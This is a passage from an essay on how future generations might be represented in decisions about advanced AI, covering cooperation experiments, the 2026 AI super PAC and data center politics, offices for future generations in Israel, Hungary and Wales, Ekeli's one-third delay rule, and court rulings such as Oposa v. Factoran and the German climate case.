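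The rule made so much difference partly because willing majorities are much more common than fully willing groups. If 68 percent of people are willing to take a fair share and groups form at random, about 81 percent of groups will have a willing majority, but only about 15 percent will consist entirely of willing people. Voting also raised the share of players who chose 10 units or less to 88 percent, probably because nobody had to fear that their restraint would be wasted.

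Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In a third set of games, three of the five members followed the median of their own votes, and the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived under full voting, compared with 1.5 percent under partial voting. The researchers compared partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. An agreement on the pace of AI that covered only some of the leading companies would have the same weakness.

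Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups left enough for the pool to refill 16.7 percent of the time without voting and 87.5 percent with it. Other groups knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, and they left enough 23.1 percent of the time without voting and 84.6 percent with it. Their situation is closer to that of people who don't know how capable an AI system must be before nobody can stop it. One of the original researchers took part, so this is not an independent replication, but the result is large and consistent.

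These games had no advocates. Voters used their votes to benefit people who had none, and the sacrifice was small, since each unit in the second study was worth five cents. Balmford and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which elected representatives decided for their voters, and cooperation fell. Legislatures also decide through elected representatives, so the result for direct voting may not carry over to them.

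Other experiments suggest that people do more for later groups when they feel connected to them. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players who had a 50 percent chance of inheriting the pool themselves generally cooperated more, although the effect vanished when they heard recorded chatter from a crowd. In both studies in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025), with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, people gave up money more often for later players from their own group than for outsiders. In the second study, the groups were Japanese and Chinese. An appeal to "our grandchildren" may therefore work better than an appeal to humanity in 2130, though the risks from advanced AI would cross borders.

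Pressure from contemporaries helps too. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports an experiment in which players could punish members of their own generation who contributed too little to a project that would benefit only later groups. Groups seldom contributed enough without punishment, and with it they did so more often, though not reliably.

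### A seat for people who are not there

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) ran a bargaining experiment in which some participants represented future generations. They recruited students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan and analyzed the decisions of 180 of them, in twelve chains of five generations with three people each. Each trio had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one they chose. The first trio could take 3,600 yen, which would reduce both of the next trio's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave those options unchanged. In seven of the chains, one member of each trio had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later trios but was paid in the same way as the others.

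Trios without an advocate chose the sustainable option in 7 of 25 cases, or 28 percent, while trios with one chose it in 21 of 35 cases, or 60 percent. The advocates' two partners also moved toward the sustainable option. By the end of the discussion, 54 percent of them favored it, compared with 28 percent of the students in the ordinary trios. Trios with an advocate also talked longer, for almost six minutes on average instead of three and a half.

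This is good evidence that a spokesperson can persuade people who have little else at stake. An even split meant each student gave up 300 yen, about three dollars at the time. Kamijo and colleagues warned that Japanese students might have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to expect, and that participants could see the later trios in the waiting room. The 60 decisions are also not fully independent, because each trio knew what earlier trios in its chain had chosen.

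The advocate also had some leverage. A trio that failed to agree within ten minutes earned nothing from the task, so a stubborn advocate could have cost the other two their money. The study doesn't show whether anyone used this threat or the others felt pressured by it. But few people who speak for future generations have a one-third share in a decision where everyone loses if the group misses the deadline.

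Later trials have had mixed results. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed people in Taiwan and analyzed 950 valid responses. Half of the respondents first answered questions that led them to imagine themselves as members of a future generation. This raised the probability that they preferred a carbon tax to the existing subsidy for renewable power by 11 percent. Respondents only stated a preference and did not have to pay the tax.

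Kuo and colleagues also review earlier work in which an imagined future generation changed decisions in rural Bangladesh but had little effect in the city. In another experiment, it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. The technique has done well in Japanese workshops on water systems and town planning, where participants deliberate together for longer. However, people who sign up for a planning workshop may already be inclined to think about the future.

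The most discouraging result comes from a study of messages sent to individuals. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or an AI-written letter in the name of their own child in 2050. Among the 1,654 parents analyzed, both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter in the child's name did no better than the stranger's.

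The analysis excluded people who had not read both futures in their message, and more people dropped out of the letter groups. This weakens the comparison, but if the parents who stayed were more interested, the dropout should have made the letters look more effective than they were. The confidence interval for donations also includes increases of up to about ten percentage points. Powdthavee and colleagues note that a study in 63 countries found writing letters to future generations to be among the best ways to raise support for climate policy. Writing a letter may engage people more than reading one.

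I think the contrast between the Japanese trios and the American parents is suggestive. Byskov and Hyams wanted spokespeople who had suffered similar harms, and relied on empathy to make people more willing to help. The American parents felt more empathy but gave no more, while the Japanese students had to reach an agreement with someone who kept pressing the issue. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the contrast. None of them included a paid opponent, whereas a legislature discussing AI will hear from several.

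### Movements for those who cannot act

Campaigns for children, animals and the unborn child have all won laws for those who could not vote, strike or sue. In each case, the leverage came from living supporters.

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children in textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the limits. An 1847 law restricted women and anyone under 18 to ten hours a day. Adult men had campaigned hard for it, partly out of pity for the children and partly because they expected their own day to shrink too, since the mills could hardly run without the workers the law covered. In the United States, Congress restricted child labor in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. A lasting federal law came only in 1938, when mass unemployment gave adults another reason to want children out of the factories.

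Campaigners for farm animals had less self-interest to draw on. Groups such as Mercy For Animals and The Humane League filmed conditions inside farms and told restaurant chains and retailers that they would publicize where the eggs came from. McDonald's promised in 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and many companies made similar pledges. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals. The hens had no bargaining power of their own, so the campaigners relied on the companies' need for customers' goodwill. A cage-free egg also costs only a few cents more, far less than AI companies would lose by slowing down.

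Opponents of abortion in the United States say they speak for the unborn child. After the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion in 1973, they organized through existing churches and relied on voters who would reject any candidate who disagreed with them on abortion. They also worked to influence which judges presidents appointed. The Court withdrew the right in 2022. A minority of voters who put one question above all others gained more influence than a larger number who cared less. The electoral backlash that Levin describes shows the limits of that influence.

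All three movements advocated for subjects who already existed. Reformers could photograph a child at a loom, and opponents of abortion could show an ultrasound image. The movements also had time to try again after a defeat. Twenty years passed between the Supreme Court striking down the American child labor law and its replacement, and 49 years between the two abortion rulings. People who want to prevent an irreversible AI outcome may not get a second attempt.

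### AI politics in 2025 and 2026

In a YouGov poll in the summer of 2025, 43 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, and opponents of abortion became powerful because they were willing to do that.

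Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, started in August 2025. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later with substantial support from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

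Leading the Future copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. In the bargaining model, the threat of punishment worsens a legislator's disagreement point. It can work without much spending if legislators believe it.

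The main test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI models. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Although his side spent more, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Each side could find something to like in the result, because a champion of regulation had lost to someone who also wanted safeguards.

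That race also distorts the overall figures. By late June, groups favoring faster innovation had spent about $22 million and groups favoring safety nearly $28 million, according to figures Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer. But in July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising.

Safety advocates also depended on a company with its own interests. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026), and barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic sells AI systems and competes with OpenAI. Its executives may be sincere about safety, and Amodei gave $1 million personally. But advocates who get their leverage from a developer can lose it when the developer's interests change, and could find it hard to use against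 that developer.

In the general election, money achieved less than either side hoped. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races, while $50.7 million went to the primaries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That result is better evidence about corporate money in general than about AI money, since it includes crypto companies' larger spending.

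The threat may have lost some force. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the super PACs during his state Senate campaign, and won. One race proves little, but it shows other legislators that a candidate can defy such pressure and still win.

### What moved the voters

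Voters used their own leverage most clearly against data centers, the large computer facilities where companies train and run AI. On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures on data centers appeared on ballots in 10 states, and voters supported limits or bans in all but one. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where an October poll found 71 percent in favor of a temporary ban on new construction. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign there and defeated the sitting Republican. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress.

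Reporters mostly attributed the votes against data centers to concerns about daily life. Trapnell lists the centers' demand for water and electricity, their use of land, and the noise of their cooling systems. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and credits Black environmental organizers who had fought similar projects for years. None of them names a duty to future generations as a reason.

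This does not show that concern about extinction had no effect. On a ballot question about a building, a voter worried about both her electricity bill and human extinction would probably have mentioned the bill. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated public anger over data centers, unwanted AI products and talk that AI might take people's jobs and perhaps kill everyone. Even the fear that AI might kill everyone is a fear for people now alive. I know of no American election in 2025 or 2026 in which an appeal to people not yet born demonstrably changed the result.

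Living children have made their own claims, but they have won more sympathy than power. Global Issues' *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (2026) describes an August meeting where more than 600 young people discussed AI and delegates presented a declaration on governing it. A UN official told them that their generation will live longest with the consequences. In September, according to Global Issues' *'Ask us first'* (2026), the UN human rights office reported on a survey of more than 1,000 children in 49 countries, who worried about fake images, misuse of their data, and AI replacing friends and teachers. Seventeen countries had joined a coalition on children's rights and AI, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that voluntary commitments were not enough. But so far, a company that ignored the children's declaration would lose very little.

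Someone who wants slower AI development for the sake of people in 2130 might therefore benefit from joining the opponents of data centers. A town's ban can delay construction, although it has little effect on a company that can build in the next county. The effect grows as more towns refuse, and in the bargaining model, enough refusals could push the developer's disagreement point from 0.8 toward 0.4.

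But the residents might use their leverage for something else. Suppose the company offers to build its own power plant, install quieter generators and pay half of everyone's electricity bill. The residents may reasonably accept, since that is what they wanted. They take their 0.3 in money and quiet nights. The data center then opens, the company trains its next model on schedule, and the advocate for future people who marched with the residents has nothing left to bargain with.

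The English mill workers of 1847 could not easily accept a deal that abandoned the children, because their own shorter day depended on the children's. Where AI might kill everyone, the living and the unborn have similarly linked interests, since the same precautions would protect both. Their interests diverge over slow harms such as lock-in, because a company or government can compensate only the people alive now. An advocate for future generations will therefore usually find stronger allies among people who fear for their own lives than among people who object to data center noise.

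## Offices, courts and delay rules for future generations

Advocates for future generations who rely on living allies lose their leverage when those allies settle. A legal power is more dependable, because an official with the authority to delay a bill can do so without public protest. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set up a public office to protect the interests of future generations. Lawyers have brought claims to court on behalf of the unborn, and political philosophers have designed ways to represent future people in parliament. Living people grant all of these powers and can also revoke them.

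### Israel's right to ask for time

In March 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations on the initiative of the legislator Joseph Lapid. The commissioner, a judge named Shlomo Shoham, received every bill. When he judged that one mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him "reasonable time" to prepare an opinion. A summary of the opinion then went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, but he had no vote or veto. The commission's translation of the law appears in a paper now on the World Future Council's website.

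The law did not say how long a reasonable time was, so Shoham could in effect delay a bill. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, compared the Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices and considered this Shoham's most significant power. Shoham seldom used it, and only behind the scenes, because he expected open delays to make enemies on all sides. He put more effort into advice, for example by joining the committee that prepared a mandatory pension law after bad forecasts had left pension funds in deficit.

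The Speaker could remove Shoham only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction, but the law gave his office less protection. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and according to Rose it formally abolished the commission in 2010. Knesset members had complained about the commission's cost and its influence over their work. FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, quotes one member who objected to an outsider "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Some religious members also suspected Shoham of a secular bias.

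Five Knesset members tried to bring the commission back with the *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), which defined future generations as people not yet born who will one day belong to the country's population. The 2001 law had left the term undefined. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) lists offices of this kind around the world, but none in Israel.

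### Hungary's commissioner becomes a deputy

The Hungarian office began in 2008, after a long campaign by the environmental group Védegylet ("Protect the Future"). It covered a narrower subject than the Israeli office but had stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, the only person who held the post in its original form, investigated more than 200 substantial environmental complaints from citizens a year. Public bodies had to answer his recommendations. He could challenge laws in the highest courts and suspend administrative decisions he thought unlawful.

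Fülöp never used the power of suspension. He told Smith that his staff was too small to defend a suspension, and that ordering one would have made him part of the government instead of its overseer. Some of his cases still brought him into conflict with wealthy supporters of the ruling party, Fidesz. In 2011, as part of a change of constitution, Viktor Orbán's government made the commissioner a deputy of the general ombudsman and took away most of the office's powers. The deputy has a tiny staff and needs the ombudsman's agreement to investigate or publish an opinion. The new constitution gives future generations a firmer place than the old one did, by obliging the state and everyone in the country to preserve natural resources for them.

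Smith thinks Fidesz kept the deputy because it had come to see protecting the environment for future generations as a nationalist cause. This shows that a government can adapt the idea of future generations to its own program.

### Wales and its duty to explain

The Welsh office has lasted the longest of the three and has the least power to delay anything. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven long-term goals for the country and requires the Welsh Government, local councils and other public bodies to work toward them. The Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General share oversight of this work (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, started work in 2016.

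Section 20 of the Act lets the commissioner review a public body and recommend changes. The body must publish a response and give its reasons if it does not follow the advice. Howe used this power twice, and the office carried out another review, Project Ynni, in 2026. The duty to respond makes refusals public. In March 2026, for example, the Welsh Government (2026) answered 46 recommendations from the commissioner individually and explained each answer. But ministers are free to refuse, and someone close to the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

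The best-known success is the Welsh government's decision not to build a motorway around the city of Newport. The government had planned to spend £1.4 billion on the 22.5-kilometer road to relieve the M4. Howe argued that the plan was incompatible with the Act and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. The first minister dropped the road in 2019, and Averchenkova and colleagues report that he publicly credited the Act. Cost and harm to wildlife also counted against the road, so it is hard to know what would have happened without a commissioner. The dispute continues. In October 2026, ahead of a new announcement about the M4, Future Generations Wales' *Don't take Wales backwards* (2026) carried a warning from the present commissioner, Derek Walker.

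The Act's wider effects are less impressive. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reported in 2025 that Walker was "frustrated at progress" and that auditors had found no "system-wide change". The office is also small, with a budget that peaked at £1.8 million under Howe. One interviewee told Averchenkova and colleagues that at least eight years passed before anyone could measure the office's impact.

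Walker has taken up AI, which has its own section in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). In November 2026, he asked for a halt to approvals of new AI data centers in Wales until there are national guidance and safeguards, according to *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026). He cannot impose a halt, but he can ask the public authorities that give planning permission for data centers, because the Act applies to them. The Act gives him nobody to ask when a company decides to train a more powerful model.

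### Why it matters when an office closes

Such bodies are often short-lived. The philosopher Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, adds the example of the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which opened in 2000 and closed in 2011.

A later parliament can reopen a closed office, but it may not be able to undo what a government did in the meantime. Suppose a government closes the office in its first year, releases the soil microbe from the earlier example in its second, and loses the next election. Its successors can reinstate the commissioner but cannot restore the soil. The office needs to exist on the day of the decision, not sixty years later when the harm appears, but a majority that wants the decision badly enough can close the office first.

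Constitutional protection would make it harder for a legislature to withdraw the authority of an office for future generations. Smith notes that no such office has ever had the entrenched status that lets constitutional courts overrule elected governments. He counts this in the offices' favor, because their authority is democratic when it comes from a legislature that can withdraw it. I think he is right, but it means the offices are weakest when they face a determined majority, which is when future people need them most.

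Public support doesn't seem to protect these institutions much. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries in which more than 75 percent of people supported them, but Smith observes that governments lose little politically by abolishing them. The political scientist Jonathan Boston explains that hardly any influential group considers a general office for the future important to its own aims, while everyone who expects to lose from the office's advice has a reason to oppose it.

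### Seats for the future and the one-third rule

Spokespeople for future generations could instead sit in parliament. Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a philosopher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has compared several designs, including two of his own.

| Design | Who speaks for future people | Who chooses them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Dobson's reserved seats (1996) | Members drawn from environmental groups | Those groups | Propose bills and vote |
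| Tine Stein's ecological council (1998) | Council members who serve a single nine-year term | Parliament | Delay bills, for a period Stein did not fix |
| Ekeli's extended franchise (2005) | Members for new "future parties", with perhaps 5 percent of the seats | All voters, who get a second vote | Propose bills, vote, and jointly delay a harmful bill for up to two years |
| Ekeli's one-third rule (2009) | Any third of the ordinary members | All voters | Delay a bill until after an election, or force a referendum |

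Reserved seats change the result only when the other members are nearly evenly divided. In a parliament of 100 members where a bill needs 51 votes, ten members representing future generations can block a bill together if at least 40 of the other 90 also oppose it. Without reserved seats, 50 members would have to oppose it. The ten can also trade their votes on minor questions for support on one they consider vital, as McGann recommended to minorities. Ekeli admitted that his second vote has a different weakness. The same people would elect both sets of members, and voters who care little about 2130 when casting their first vote may care no more when casting their second.

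Ekeli's *Constitutional Experiments* (2009) replaces the special members with new rights for ordinary ones. If at least a third of the members believe that a bill could seriously harm later generations, they can demand that parliament wait until after the next election to pass it. They can also demand a referendum, held between one and two years later. They must first present a plausible case that the bill threatens serious harm, and the burden of proof then passes to those who reject it. Opponents of the delay, say a tenth of the members, can ask a constitutional court to rule whether the case is good enough.

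Ekeli's rule gives opponents another election before the harm begins. Suppose 60 of the 100 members want to release the microbe, and the other 40 have a 30 percent chance of winning the next election. Under ordinary majority rule, farmers start using the microbe at once. If the opponents win, they can ban it, but it will already be in the soil. Under Ekeli's rule, 34 of the opponents can postpone the decision until after the election, which gives them a 30 percent chance of preventing the release altogether. In Andrae's terms, the decision is still reversible as well as revisable when the election takes place.

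Only living people vote in the extra round. Ekeli hopes that a campaign about the bill will make them think harder about their descendants, but he says it is an open question how much it would. The length of the delay also depends on when the bill is introduced. With elections every four years, a bill might have to wait four years or only a few weeks, and a government could introduce its most dangerous bills just before an election. Like any option, the delay is worth more if somebody uses it to test the microbe.

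Similar rules have existed, though nobody designed them for future generations. For most of the twentieth century, 67 of the 200 members of Finland's parliament could postpone an ordinary law until after the next election. Parliament weakened the rule in 1987 and abolished it in 1992. The rule gave Finnish governments a strong reason to recruit enough parties to control two thirds of the seats, which left only a small opposition to contest the next election. *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Ekeli, 2016) raises the related worry that nobody can use its proposed rule if short-sighted members permanently hold more than two thirds of the seats. Finland's experience suggests that the rule may encourage such majorities.

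In Denmark, a third of the members of parliament can demand a referendum on most bills. They have done so only once in over seventy years, in 1963, when voters rejected four land laws. The right has not paralyzed the country, but it may still have influenced many bills, because a minority can use the threat of a referendum to bargain.

### Decisions that never reach parliament

Ekeli's rule can delay only bills. In November 2026, Anthropic itself decided to postpone the pretraining of its next model. If it had chosen to start early instead, a third of Congress could not have objected under a rule like Ekeli's, because there would have been no bill to delay. The real offices had the same limitation. Shoham could demand documents from a state company but not from a private one. Fülöp could in principle have suspended a data center's permit, but he would not have learned anything about the models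 inside by doing so.

A delay rule could protect AI companies. Where the law does not restrict AI, any restriction requires a bill. Legislators who expect AI to cure diseases could argue that a safety law would seriously harm future people. If they persuaded a third of the legislature, companies could carry on as before for up to four years. By the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive well within that time. Rose warned that giving more people the power to hold up laws may lead to gridlock, which does not necessarily help future generations. I think gridlock would often hurt them when private companies control a fast-moving technology.

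Ekeli answers the charge of deadlock by saying that his rule prevents a majority only from acting hastily, since a simple majority still decides in the end. This answer works well for the microbe, where nothing happens until parliament acts, but it fails where the danger grows while parliament waits. The rule would work better if it covered only laws whose effects nobody could undo. A two-year limit on training large models would then be exempt, because a later majority could let it lapse and recover most of what was lost. The rule would still cover a law that handed the tax system to software no official understood.

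Before a delay rule can apply to a company, a legislature has to create a decision that officials can delay, such as whether to license the training of a model or permit its release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would do something like this. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. None had become law by December 4.

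Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require outside approval before a company released an advanced model. This check would come late, after the company had trained the model and perhaps used it for months in its own research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would apply earlier. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

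A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 differs most from Ekeli's approach. As The Next Web described it in October, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A harm that takes decades to develop might never count as imminent. Ekeli's rule instead requires the other side to respond once a minority has made a plausible case.

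These American proposals are safety laws for the general public that would protect future people incidentally. The protection is least certain against slow harms such as lock-in. A regulator that tests models for dangerous abilities may find nothing wrong with a helpful, well-behaved system that a government gradually comes to depend on.

### Whose rights the courts recognized

Courts can consider the interests of future generations without waiting for a bill, but someone has to bring a case. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked the courts to cancel the country's logging licenses and stop the government from issuing new ones. After a trial judge dismissed the case, the Supreme Court of the Philippines reinstated it and held that the children could sue for themselves, the rest of their generation and future generations. The court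 based this on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthy environment and on each generation's responsibility to the next.

This is the clearest case of a national supreme court allowing somebody to sue on behalf of the unborn, but its practical effect was smaller than its fame suggests. The court decided that the children had a case worth hearing and sent it back for trial. It did not cancel any licenses, and the plaintiffs did not pursue the case to a judgment. The court also did not need to rely on the unborn to reach its result, because the children expected to live with the damage and would have had standing themselves.

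Justice Marvic Leonen, who joined the court later, warned in 2014 that people who sue for others may block the arguments of those who cannot take part. He was writing a separate opinion in a case about damage that an American warship had done to a coral reef. If the children had lost at trial, a judge might have treated a later generation's claim as already settled.

The German Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in March 2021, when it ruled that part of a 2019 climate law was unconstitutional because the law already interfered with the freedom of young people. The young plaintiffs, including the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, had challenged the law because it required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent by 2030 but had too few provisions for the years after that. The court reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited further amount of carbon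 dioxide, and that the law allowed people to use up most of it by 2030. It concluded that everyone would then have to cut back so sharply that almost every freedom would suffer, since nearly everything people do still causes emissions. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 percent.

The rights in this case belonged to living people. The court stated that people not yet born have no fundamental rights that anyone could assert in court. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, but this duty gives no individual a matching right. The ruling still benefits the unborn, because some of the people who will be alive after 2030 were already old enough to sue.

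A young German could try the same argument against a law that put public administration in the hands of AI systems nobody could replace, because it would restrict the plaintiff's own freedom in middle age. But the climate case relied on scientists' estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany had left to emit, which let the judges see that emitting more early would leave less for later. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much human control over government remains, or how much of it a given contract uses up, so a court might well find the argument too speculative.

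The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered future generations in an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. After a campaign by law students from Pacific islands, the UN General Assembly had asked the court what states owe to present and future generations. The court found unanimously that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and that a state that breaches them may have to make reparation. It used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties, but did not recognize a separate right that belongs to the unborn. The court said that even living individuals can hold a state responsible only if a particular treaty or other source of law gives them that right.

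The same court had dealt with a more sudden kind of irreversible harm in 1996, in an opinion on nuclear weapons requested by the General Assembly. The court noted that the environment includes the health of "generations unborn", but it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defense, when its survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. A government that believed it had to build a dangerous AI system before an enemy did would probably also argue that its survival was at stake.

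### Promises by the UN and the EU

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which defines them as all generations that "do not yet exist". Unlike the American bills, it is entirely about people not yet born. It is also legally the weakest of these measures. Governments promise to take future generations into account, including when they govern new technologies, but the declaration is not a treaty and has no procedure for complaints about broken promises. Governments agreed to review their progress at a meeting in the Assembly session that begins in 2028.

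UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a special envoy for future generations in 2021. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations takes note of the proposal but does not create the post. I know of no appointment since, and Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026. An envoy could have lobbied governments and coordinated UN agencies but would have had no power to delay decisions.

The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, since December 2024. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. His main product is supposed to be a strategy on intergenerational fairness, which the European Commission planned for 2026. His task covers fairness among living age groups, such as the young and the retired, as well as toward people not yet born. A strategy can shape the laws that the Commission proposes, but it does not bind the member states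 or let anyone block a decision. Unlike Shoham, Micallef has a vote in the body that proposes European law, though it is one of 27.

### Can one official know what later people want?

The Welsh annual report opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an invented ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks the people of today for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. She is a representative claim in Saward's sense, and she praises the work of the office that invented her. There is little harm in this, since almost anyone would want clean air. But the foreword shows how easily those who speak for future people can invent one who approves of their work.

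Members of the Knesset often asked Shoham what entitled him to speak for the unborn. He answered that he only wanted to leave them the widest possible range of choices. Smith finds this answer too simple, because people who disagree about religion or growth also disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. A new motorway, for example, keeps some options open and closes others.

The objection is weaker if a commissioner checks only whether later citizens could undo a decision, because this requires much less guessing about what they will want, as Thompson's idea of trusteeship suggests. The office would then not address most of the subjects in the Welsh Act, such as school food or cycling, and it would be harder to accuse of imposing its own preferences.

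Smith's own remedy is public participation. The offices would consult groups of citizens chosen by lot, who would hear evidence and work through the trade-offs before giving advice. The groups would include people with different beliefs and incomes, so the commissioner would not have to rely on one person's outlook. They might also give the office defenders among people alive today. Wales went part of the way by holding a national conversation before it passed the Act, and some people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed think this has made the Act harder to reverse.

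Who appoints the commissioner is just as important. Israel left the choice to a committee of three legislators and three academics, which needed four votes to recommend a candidate. Anyone who had been active in party politics in the previous two years was ineligible. In Wales the government appoints the commissioner who will criticize it, and some of those interviewed would rather have the Welsh parliament make the appointment. But Ekeli predicted that the parties in a legislature would fill Stein's ecological council with their own supporters, and that they would try harder the more power the council had.

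Dobson's design gives the seats for future generations to the environmental movement, so one group captures them from the start. Ekeli objected that environmentalists are not the only people who care about later generations and have no special access to the truth about what is good for those generations. The problem would be worse with AI, because both the people who want to slow it down and the people who want to speed it up would apply for seats reserved for groups concerned about its long-term effects. AI companies already fund political campaigns on both sides, and they would have a strong reason to fund the applicants.

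Ekeli's one-third rule avoids choosing between them, because any third of the members can use it. Members who dislike a bill for other reasons can therefore use it too, by claiming concern for future generations. Ekeli relies on the courts to reject weak cases and on voters to punish obvious abuse. He also thinks that even an insincere demand may do some good, since the members who make it have to argue in public about the bill's long-term effects and the other side would have to reply.
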